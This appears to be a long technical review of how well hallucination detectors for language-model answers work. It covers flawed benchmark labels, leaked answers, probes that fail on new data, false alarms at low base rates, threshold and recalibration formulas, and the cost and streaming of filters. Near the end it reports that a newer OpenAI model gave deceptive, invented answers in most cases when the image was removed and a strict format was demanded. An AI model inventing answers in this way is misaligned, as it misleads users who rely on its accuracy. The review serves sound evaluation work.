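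*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much such mistakes matter. The researchers had three people check 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, including many on which ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. People considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge labeled as hallucinations. The researchers then scored existing detectors against ROUGE-L's labels and against the judge's. The table shows the detectors' AUROC for Mistral-7B on the same question set.

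| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning between samples | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | Variation in hidden states between samples | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | How many independent directions the hidden states span | 0.925 | 0.678 |

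The paper gives the drop for perplexity as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower score. Measured from the starting score, the drop is 31%, and this is the worst case. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC of semantic entropy across three question sets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760. Replacing ROUGE-L labels with the judge's labels also changed the order of the detectors in the table, with semantic entropy replacing eRank as the best.

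Answer length is part of the problem. ROUGE-L penalizes long answers, so a detector that only reacts to length will appear accurate when ROUGE-L supplies the labels. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no facts but raised AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

Answer length still helped identify wrong answers when the judge's labels were used, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With five example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. The length of a single answer scored 0.693 and takes almost no computation to measure. A developer could use length as a weak signal, but an instruction to write shorter answers might remove it.

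Human labels can be wrong too. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They also relabeled most of RAGTruth's test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had. Against their new labels, LettuceDetect had a precision of 91% but a recall of 55%, for an F1 of 68%. The larger version of LettuceDetect had an F1 of 79% on the original labels.

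The new labels may favour detectors built on language models. Yu and colleagues used a language model to flag answers whose original labels looked wrong, and two of the team then reviewed those answers. Their own detector, which also uses a language model, ranked first on the relabelled data. But they also checked 70 labels the model had not flagged and found over 98% correct, and other people produced the 408-answer set.

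Using a language model to write the final labels is riskier. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a test set made at Amazon with human labels for 3,224 answers. They also had an LLM judge label the answers, and it was right 74.9% of the time. A similar judge, with three examples added to its prompt, had an F1 of 0.929 against the first judge's labels but 0.692 against the human ones. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and scoring against the first judge's labels counted those mistakes as correct.

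### Tests that give away the answer

HaluEval, a popular test set, contains wrong answers that researchers asked ChatGPT to write. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) point out that researchers often test detectors on HaluEval with the correct answer and the invented one in the same prompt. They found this problem in four of the six datasets they examined. A detector that reads the model's activations may then respond to differences in wording between the two answers. A live filter could not use those differences because it never has the correct answer beside the wrong one.

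To measure this, the researchers built a baseline that compares only the wording of the two answers, giving more weight to rare words. It has no access to the model, and its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98. They then tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and the table shows some of the results. They report that in RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt does not contain the answers.

| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
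|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.98 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI, a probe trained on several samples | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

When the researchers repeated the HaluEval test with answers that Llama wrote freely, the AUROC of their own method, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of its apparent performance came from the leaked answers.

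Leaked answers do not explain the low scores, however. Fifteen of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, even though they could have exploited the leak there. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these methods fail. Some may have failed because the researchers had to write their own versions.

The best evidence that some detectors work is that DRIFT and SAPLMA scored about 0.91 on HaluBench. Both are probes trained on labeled answers, and both averaged 0.88 across 12 models from six families. This result needs some caution because an LLM judge supplied the labels, and the wording baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording alone still partly predicts the labels. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places, such as DRIFT's AUROC on a medical dataset, which is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

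Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with a different kind of detector. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to classify answers, and its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Some of this gap comes from the base rate, since half of HaluEval's answers are faulty, compared with about a third in the other sets. But accuracy also fell, from 99.6% on HaluEval to 87.4% on RAGTruth's questions and 72.7% on TRIVIA+. Wrong answers that a model invents on request seem easier to detect than those it gives while trying to be right, so vendors who report results on planted errors are probably reporting a best case.

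### Results on new data

A detector can also learn a shortcut that works only on its own test set. In RAGTruth, for example, venue descriptions contain hallucinations far more often than the other answers. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that flags every venue description and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's answers, its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 to 0.746 for ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on its memory instead of the supplied text.

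ReDeEP lost most of its apparent accuracy when the tasks were scored separately. The token-based version scored 0.73 on all three tasks together, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on venue descriptions. The researchers showed that a probe could identify the venue task perfectly from Llama's activations, because those prompts contain structured data. A probe trained on the whole dataset can therefore do fairly well by recognizing the format of the prompt.

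They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages from another dataset, SQuAD. AUROC was 0.51 for a linear probe, 0.52 for ReDeEP and 0.55 for SAPLMA. Linear probes did almost as badly when moved between tasks within RAGTruth, scoring from 0.45 to 0.56. ReDeEP has settings that researchers tune for each dataset, although it isn't trained on labels in the usual way. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

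The SQuAD result may overstate the failure because the labels changed as well as the questions. People marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. The main results also come from one small model released in 2023.

Other probes have worked better on data they weren't trained on. The entity probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long factual answers also worked on medical and mathematical ones. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their Grounding Probe only on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluEval. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

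Answer length may explain part of the strong result on questions. In RAGTruth, length alone predicts faulty answers to questions with an AUROC of 0.71, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval are also longer. A probe trained on RAGTruth that relied on length would therefore do well on HaluEval too. The weaker scores on dialogue and summaries are probably a better guide to how a probe will perform on a new kind of text.

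Detectors are also less accurate on longer documents. In TRIVIA+, the supplied text averages 9,300 characters and can reach 94,000, whereas RAGTruth's question passages never exceed 2,800. All six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared did worse when the text exceeded 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504, while a plain LLM judge's fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621. A score on short passages may therefore not apply when a company answers questions from long manuals or contracts.

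### The conflict over RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call this the ceiling for detection from activations. Rathmayr and colleagues also used activations and report 0.88 to 0.89 on the same dataset. Probes would be useless for checking answers against documents if the first result holds, but better than most alternatives if the second does. Dubanowska and colleagues report a result between the two.

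| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Dubanowska and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all tasks together | 0.43–0.57 | 0.80 for a linear probe | 0.88–0.89 |
| AUROC within single tasks | Not reported | 0.64–0.69 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Data | 500 answers, 80% for training | One model's answers | 15,090 for training, 2,700 for testing |
| Activations read from | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama 2 7B, which wrote the answers | Four models that did not write the answers |

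The range of 0.43 to 0.57 is not quite accurate, because the same paper's results include 0.39 for one method and 0.78 for another, which trains a probe on how much the activations vary across ten samples. The 0.78 is well above the researchers' supposed ceiling, but they don't discuss it.

Chance explains the differences among their methods but not the gap between the papers. Training on 80% of 500 answers leaves 100 for testing, about 31 of them faulty. Guessing on a test that small would give an AUROC between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of cases. DRIFT's 0.47 therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, but a probe with a true AUROC of 0.88 would almost never score that low.

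The amount of training data is a more likely cause. DRIFT had 400 training answers and 49,164 numbers to learn from in each, so it could easily have memorized them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that results on RAGTruth were still unstable with all 400 answers. In a separate experiment with 5,000 training answers, Rathmayr and colleagues measured 0.73 to 0.80, although they warn against comparing these figures directly with their main results. More data seems to help, but a shortage of it may not be the only cause. On HaluBench, DRIFT performed about as well with 20 training answers as with 400, so a small training set is enough when the pattern is clear.

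The choice of model doesn't explain the gap by itself, because RAGTruth contains no answers written by Llama-3.3-70B or by the models that Rathmayr and colleagues used.

A mismatch between answers and labels could explain much more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely, but they list the original expert annotations as the source of the labels. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and the researchers kept the labels for the old ones, many labels would describe text that the probe never read, and nearly every detector would look useless. If they instead passed the original answers through Llama, the labels would be valid and this explanation would fail. The paper doesn't make clear which they did. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models and avoids this problem by using a language model to label their new answers.

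Differences in protocol explain a smaller part of the gap. Combining tasks with different fault rates raises the Grounding Probe's AUROC, and averaging over the three tasks instead lowers its best result from 0.894 to 0.859. Answer length matters little, since the score was 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. Even on summaries, their hardest task, every version scored at least 0.77.

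The papers show that probes can work on RAGTruth, and they suggest that small training sets partly explain the near-chance results. Nobody has settled the question by training DRIFT on the 15,090 answers and the Grounding Probe on the 400, then testing both on the same answers after confirming that each label belongs to the text the probe read. Rathmayr and colleagues also have not tested their probe against the corrected RAGTruth labels. If the original annotators missed as many faults as Yu and colleagues found, the 0.89 partly measures agreement with incomplete labels.

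### What a trustworthy test needs

*Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, points out that scores also depend on how a benchmark's researchers obtained the answers and which faults they labeled. A developer can control both by testing a detector on the application's own logs.

The test should use answers that the model wrote freely in response to real questions. Planted errors can confirm that a filter is switched on, but a detector that catches a planted wrong date may miss a wrong date that the model generated with high confidence.

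At least two people should label each answer independently. After two rounds of training, Amazon's annotators, who worked with long documents, were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each answer. A language model can speed up labelling by suggesting faults, since the one in *LEMON* rarely missed a clear hallucination and most of its errors were false alarms. People still need to check a random sample of the answers it passed, and the model that suggests faults should not be the detector under test.

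The developer should then compare the detector with methods that take a few minutes to build, such as flagging the longest answers, flagging everything from the task with the most faults, or training a simple classifier on the words alone. If the detector barely beats these, it has probably learned the same shortcuts. Scoring each task separately will show whether the detector only recognizes the riskiest task.

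Some topics and documents should be held out of training and used only for testing. A probe for a voting assistant could be trained on questions about registration and tested on questions about mail ballots. All the answers based on one document should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the detector may score well by recognizing the document.

Finally, the test has to use answers from the model now in production. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) warns that newer models may make subtler errors than those in older test sets. Even TRIVIA+, published in May 2026, uses answers from two small open models and a commercial one released in 2024. A developer who updates the chatbot should collect new answers and run the test again.

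Such a test needs more answers than most teams expect. If it contains 30 faulty answers and the detector catches 70% of them, the true recall could plausibly be up to 16 points higher or lower. With 100 faulty answers, the margin shrinks to 9 points. If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, a team would have to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 faulty ones.

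## How many of a filter's alarms are correct in live use?

Even a detector that did well on a well-designed test can raise mostly false alarms in live use, because faulty answers are usually much rarer there. In RAGTruth's test set, 34.9% of the answers contain a hallucination. A leading model may make a serious error in only a few percent of its answers, so the detector has many more good answers to flag by mistake.

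### Why rare faults mean more false alarms

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the recall *r*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *rb* is the share of all answers that are faulty and set off an alarm, and *f*(1 − *b*) is the share that are sound but set one off. The table applies the formula to 100,000 answers and a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

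| Base rate | Faulty answers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35,000 | 28,000 | 6,500 | 81% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a 2% base rate, sound answers outnumber faulty ones 49 to 1, so recall must be 49 times the false positive rate for half of the alarms to be correct. A detector with 80% recall can therefore wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of sound answers. The best entity probe described earlier caught 72% of invented entities at a 10% false positive rate, a ratio of only about 7.

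The filter can still be useful despite its low precision. At a 2% base rate, 400 of the 88,600 answers it passes are faulty, so it reduces the error rate among the answers users see from 2% to about 0.5%. It also interrupts 9,800 sound answers.

Political bias can be much rarer. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT has an upper limit of 0.01% of all answers. At that rate, the same detector would raise 8 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The operator could run it only on political requests. If those made up 1% of traffic and produced all the biased answers, false alarms would fall to about 100 and precision would rise from 0.08% to 7.5%. Skipping requests that rarely produce faults can therefore help more than a modest improvement in the detector.

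### Long answers and multiple filters

False alarms add up when a filter checks each claim separately, as in the earlier fact-checking example with 30 claims. If an answer contains 20 sound claims and the filter wrongly flags each one 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but they probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower the figure. To keep false alarms to 2% of such answers, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of sound claims.

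Suppose that 2% of these 20-claim answers contain one false claim, and the filter catches 80% of false claims. It would flag 86% of the faulty answers, sometimes only because it wrongly flagged a sound claim. It would also flag 33% of the sound answers, so only about 5% of its alarms would be for faulty answers.

Running several filters produces more false alarms than running one. Suppose an operator checks every answer for groundedness, misinformation and political bias, and each filter wrongly flags 10% of the answers that have nothing wrong with them. Together the filters flag 27% of those answers if their mistakes are independent, and 30% if no two filters flag the same one.

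Requiring two detectors for the same fault to agree raises precision. Two independent detectors, each with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, would both flag 64% of faulty answers and 1% of sound ones. At a 2% base rate, precision would rise from 14% to 57%. Real detectors share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### How often current models are wrong

OpenAI has measured errors on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use, using another model to check the answers by searching the web. The table combines two of these tests. The first is from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart about GPT-5 and older models. The second is from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), and the figures for the second come from a summary by the website Aigazine.

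| Test | Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chart | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 chart | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 chart | GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 chart | GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

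GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tests. In the second, its share of incorrect claims was a quarter of what it was in the first, but its share of responses with a major error was higher. Differences in the prompts or the grading are a likely explanation, so an operator shouldn't treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

As OpenAI points out, error rates are far lower for claims than for responses because most responses contain many claims. To estimate a filter's precision, its operator has to use the error rate for whichever of the two the filter checks. A filter with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 33% on whole GPT-5.2 responses and 6% on single claims.

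Web access lowers the hallucination rate. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran.pages.dev, 2025), a blog post that cites Mashable, gives an average of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and a lower figure with browsing. OpenAI's card reports rates below 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and news, though these are probably shares of claims rather than responses.

OpenAI's newer results come from deliberately hard prompts. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results on fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI expects error rates on those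 conversations to be much higher than in production.

Neither of these 2026 documents gives a rate for ordinary traffic. If the improvements also hold there, a leading model with web search probably makes a major error in at most a few percent of its answers.

The base rate can be much higher for particular tasks. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 12.0% on a demanding test of document summaries from the company Vectara. In the October test of voting questions, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. If a voting assistant had that base rate, 56% of the example detector's alarms would be correct, four times the share at a base rate of 2%.

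### A probe at a 10% base rate

Rathmayr and colleagues report their Grounding Probe's results separately for each of the six models in RAGTruth. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its test answers and GPT-3.5 in 10.2%. The most accurate version of the probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all six models together, but only about 0.40 on these two. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.894 to 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for GPT-3.5, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would hardly notice the drop in F1.

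The researchers don't report precision separately, but its range can be calculated from the F1 score of 0.405. If the probe caught at least half of the faulty answers, only 25% to 34% of its alarms were correct.

The lower base rate accounts for much of the drop. If the probe's recall on the whole test set was 80%, its F1 there implies a false positive rate of about 16%. The same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.48 at GPT-4's base rate. The rest of the drop probably comes from errors that are harder to detect and a threshold of 0.5 that doesn't suit these models. Combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised F1 to between 0.56 and 0.58, still well below the combination's 0.82 on the full test set.

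### False alarms in a medical assistant

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) evaluated an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device and answers from 87 guideline documents. Nurses have not yet used the prototype in their work. To test groundedness, Ren gave three models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and had each model answer under three prompts, which produced nine sets of answers.

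Lynx, the specialized judge described earlier, checked every answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the answers Lynx marked as failing and sorted them into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Ren counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. By that count, the share of answers containing a hallucination ranged from 1.0% to 6.7% across the sets.

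Ren reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx, which means that 43% to 64% of its alarms were false. But the paper's own counts imply a precision of about 0.47 to 0.93, and Ren doesn't explain the difference.

Even the higher range includes a set in which most alarms were false. For Gemma 4, a small model, with its original prompt, GPT-5 confirmed 79 of Lynx's alarms and attributed 90 others to omissions or refusals. Those 90 answers were only about 3% of the answers without a confirmed hallucination, but they outnumbered the correct alarms because hallucinations were so rare. These alarms were false only under Ren's definition, since an answer that omits a treatment step or refuses to help may still be inadequate for a nurse.

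Rereading the alarms does not reveal the errors that Lynx missed. To estimate how many there were, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed in each set, and extrapolated. The resulting hallucination rates ranged from 19% to 96%. Ren considers them unreliable because GPT-5 counted medically sound details as unsupported if they were not in the three supplied passages, which penalized long answers. The objection is reasonable, but if just the lowest estimate, 19%, were right, Lynx would have caught only about one in seven hallucinations in that set. The study is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about recall.

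Ren traced 16 of the apparent failures to guideline passages that contradict each other. For example, emergency contraception should be repeated after vomiting within three hours of the dose according to one document, but within two hours according to another. An answer that follows either document contradicts the other, so better calibration of the detector would not fix these failures.

Ren also had a judge look for dangerous advice in answers to 312 clinical cases from Kenya, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the answers the judge flagged. With the original prompt, the judge flagged four answers from Gemma 3n, an older model, and Claude found all four dangerous. The judge flagged only one of Gemma 4's answers across all three prompts, and Claude found this was a false alarm because the answer gave standard first aid for a choking child. These counts are tiny and no clinician has confirmed Claude's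 verdicts, but they fit the formula, under which alarms about a safer model are more likely to be false.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is faulty, *C*_fp the cost of a false alarm and *C*_fn the cost of a miss. If the filter acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*_fp, because acting does harm only when the answer is sound. If it passes the answer, the expected cost is *pC*_fn. Acting is cheaper when

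*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn)

The table uses invented values for the harm each error does. In the medical case, a false alarm makes a nurse spend a minute checking the guideline, while a miss could lead to a wrong dose. In the casual case, a false alarm takes away a good answer about a film, and a miss leaves the user with a harmless mistake.

| | Drug dose | Film trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 3 |
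| Cost of a miss | 50 | 1 |
| Threshold | 1/51, or about 2% | 3/4, or 75% |
| Expected cost of acting if *p* = 30% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Expected cost of passing if *p* = 30% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Better choice | Act | Pass |

An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong should therefore set off the medical filter but not the casual one. The medical filter will interrupt many correct answers, which is justified because missing an error there is much worse than raising a false alarm. In Ren's test, the version of Gemma 4 chosen for the assistant hallucinated in 3.3% of its answers. This is above the 2% threshold, so without a detector the nurse should check every answer. A detector saves work only if it can identify answers whose risk of being wrong is below 2%.

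Adding a warning to a sound answer usually does less harm than blocking it, so a filter that only warns can have a lower threshold than one that blocks.

Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a detector that separates good from bad poorly. Ren tried to screen out irrelevant guideline passages by setting a minimum similarity to the question. The loosest cutoff kept 90% of the highly relevant passages, but only 26% of the passages it kept were highly relevant. The strictest cutoff raised that share to 41% but discarded about three quarters of the highly relevant passages.

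### Recalibrating on local answers

The threshold rule requires real probabilities, but a detector's scores often reflect the base rate of its training or test data. If only the base rate changes, the operator can correct the scores by converting them to odds:

new odds = old odds × [*b*₁/(1 − *b*₁)] / [*b*₀/(1 − *b*₀)]

Here *b*₀ is the base rate at which the scores were accurate and *b*₁ is the live base rate. Suppose a detector's scores were accurate at a base rate of 35%, and the live base rate is 2%. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.0204/0.538 gives odds of 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13%. A score of 0.50 becomes 3.7%. The operator would set the filter to act at a raw score of about 0.35 to apply the 2% medical threshold, and about 0.99 to apply the 75% casual threshold.

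This correction assumes that faulty answers and sound answers each still receive the same range of scores as before. New topics or a different writing style can break that assumption. A safer approach is to have people label a sample of the application's own answers, then fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. A common curve is *p* = σ(*a*·logit(*s*) + *c*), where *s* is the raw score, logit(*s*) is the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The constant *c* corrects for the base rate, and *a* corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious.

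When faults are rare, labeling random answers is inefficient, because 1,000 answers at a 2% base rate include only about 20 faulty ones. The operator can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and weight the results to correct for this. If the filter flags 500 of 10,000 answers, reviewers could check all 500 and a random 500 of the 9,500 it passed, counting each of the passed answers they check 19 times. Without this weighting, faults would look much more common than they are.

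### Why a model update can undo the calibration

OpenAI reported a 60% reduction for Sol on hard prompts. If an update cut an application's base rate by the same proportion, from 5% to 2%, the example detector's precision would fall from 30% to 14%. Users who see the alarms may think the filter has got worse, even though precision fell because the chatbot improved.

Model updates can also make errors more common. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5.1 has to answer factual questions from memory, it declines fewer of them than Mythos 5 does. It therefore gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

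A model update may lower the overall rate of deceptive responses while raising the rate for one kind of request. OpenAI found that the share of deceptive responses in ordinary traffic, a category that includes invented facts and citations, fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. But when testers removed the image from a question and demanded an answer in a strict format, the share was 34.3% for the older model and 88.8% for the newer one. An application that reads numbers from uploaded charts could therefore produce more invented answers after an update that lowered the overall rate.

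An update can change recall and the false positive rate too. In tests by Darshan and colleagues, repeated errors, which sampling detects poorly, made up 16% to 77% of errors, depending on the model and the questions. An update can also change answer length, which could shift the scores of any detector that responds to length. On OpenAI's HealthBench test, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant.

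A provider can update a model without changing its name. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding product, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. Operators should record the exact version where the provider identifies it, and label a new sample whenever the version changes.

The share of answers that the filter flags is easy to monitor, but it can stay the same while precision falls. At a 5% base rate, the example detector flags 13.5% of answers, with a precision of 30%. If an update lowers the base rate to 2% and raises the false positive rate from 10% to about 12%, the detector still flags 13.5% of answers, but its precision falls to 12%.

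## What does filtering cost, and what should happen after an alarm?

What a filter costs to run depends mainly on how much text a language model writes for each check. A token classifier or probe reads the answer once and writes nothing. An LLM judge writes a verdict, repeated sampling produces several new answers, and a fact-checker writes search queries and verdicts for every claim.

### Delay and computing cost

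vLLM timed HaluGate on ordinary processors (CPUs), and Rathmayr and colleagues timed LettuceDetect and their Grounding Probe on A100 GPU. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the guide to a judge that searches a customer's documents, gives times for OpenAI's hosted service. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, report times for tools that look up each claim.

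| Method | Typical time per answer | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 53–81 ms | A100 |
| HaluGate, all stages | 76 ms | CPU |
| Grounding Probe | 60–198 ms | A100 |
| LLM judge without search | 0.5–5 s (vLLM's estimate) | Local GPU or hosted GPT-4 |
| LLM judge with document search | 7–34 s | OpenAI's hosted models |
| VeriFastScore | About 15 s | 8-billion-parameter model and Google Search |
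| FActScore | 40 s | Hosted model and Wikipedia |
| VeriScore | About 100 s | Language models and Google Search |
| BAFE | 7.2 minutes | Hosted model, Wikipedia and Google Search |
| SAFE | 28.7 minutes | Hosted model and Google Search |

The tests used different texts and machines, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Zhao and colleagues ran FActScore, BAFE and SAFE without parallel processing, so a live service could shorten those times by using it. The time repeated sampling takes depends on the chatbot. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier estimate that repeated sampling often raises costs five- to tenfold, which is one reason they chose an LLM judge for the monitoring company Datadog.

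Judge models are slow mostly because they generate text. Rathmayr and colleagues instead read only a 3-billion-parameter model's probability of answering "yes". This check took 41 milliseconds but was much less accurate than the probe. Turning off written explanations cut the median delay of OpenAI's judge by 40% on average, with no loss of accuracy.

Medians also don't show how long the slowest requests take. With GPT-4.1 mini, the default model, half of OpenAI's checks finished within 7.1 seconds, but one in 20 took more than 43. With GPT-5, one in 20 took about nine minutes or more, and AUROC was lower (0.854, against 0.876 with GPT-4.1 mini). A live filter therefore needs a time limit and a rule for answers it could not check. If the judge returns garbled output, OpenAI's tool leaves the answer unflagged and adds an error message to the result. Unless the application looks for that message,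 it will treat the answer as having passed the check.

Small detectors slow down as the documents get longer. HaluGate's token classifier takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 milliseconds with 16,000. Both times are short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM gives as a typical time to generate an answer.

Prices differ just as much. vLLM puts a GPT-4 judge at $0.01 to $0.03 per request, and Zhao and colleagues paid about $0.07 per answer for BAFE and $0.49 for SAFE. At 100,000 answers a day, the daily cost would be $1,000 to $3,000 for the judge, $6,700 for BAFE and $49,300 for SAFE.

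### Holding text back or showing it first

An application that streams its answers can hold the whole answer until the check is complete, release it in checked pieces, or show text immediately and stop if the filter finds a fault. *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, describes the last two options. The software collects a chunk of 200 tokens and checks it together with the 50 tokens before it, so that the detector can read sentences that cross a chunk boundary. If the "stream_first" setting is on, the user receives each chunk before the check runs, and a fault ends the stream with an error message. If it is off, the user sees only chunks that have passed.

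Whether releasing text in chunks helps depends on the detector's speed. Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second and keeps writing while the filter checks one chunk at a time.

| | First text, 0.1-second check | Last text, 0.1-second check | First text, 7-second check | Last text, 7-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 12.1 s | 12.1 s | 19 s | 19 s |
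| Hold each 200-token chunk | 4.1 s | 12.1 s | 11 s | 25 s |

When a fast classifier checks the answer in chunks, the user starts reading eight seconds sooner than if it checked the whole answer once, and finishes no later. A slow judge takes longer to check each chunk than the model takes to write it, so the answer arrives in bursts and ends six seconds later than it would with a single check.

Checking a streamed answer in smaller chunks shortens the wait for the first text but gives the detector less context. If an answer names Arizona in its first sentence and gives a deadline 250 tokens later, the chunk being checked may contain the date but not the state. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Bedrock's agents run a check every 50 characters by default, which is about eight words and often too short to contain a full claim.

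Some checks cannot work on partial text. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS tells developers to submit complete responses. Bedrock's relevance check accepts an answer if any chunk is relevant, so when a response is streamed, it may identify an irrelevant answer only after the user has received all of it.

Default settings differ between providers. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that holds the answer until every check finishes, and recommends streaming only for low-risk uses. By default, Bedrock also checks text before showing it, while NVIDIA's library shows the text first and checks it afterwards.

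### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast, cheap detector on every answer and a slower, more expensive one only on the answers the first cannot settle. The average time or money spent per answer is *c*₁ + *e*·*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts the first and second checks use and *e* is the share of answers sent to the second. If an 81-millisecond classifier sends 15% of answers to a 7-second judge, the average delay is 1.1 seconds, but users whose answers go to the judge wait just over 7 seconds.

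As in HaluGate, the second detector cannot recover faults that the first one misses. If the classifier forwards 90% of faulty answers and the judge catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 72% of all faulty answers. A cascade therefore works best when the first stage is reliable about the answers it decides without the judge, even if it is unreliable about the ones it forwards.

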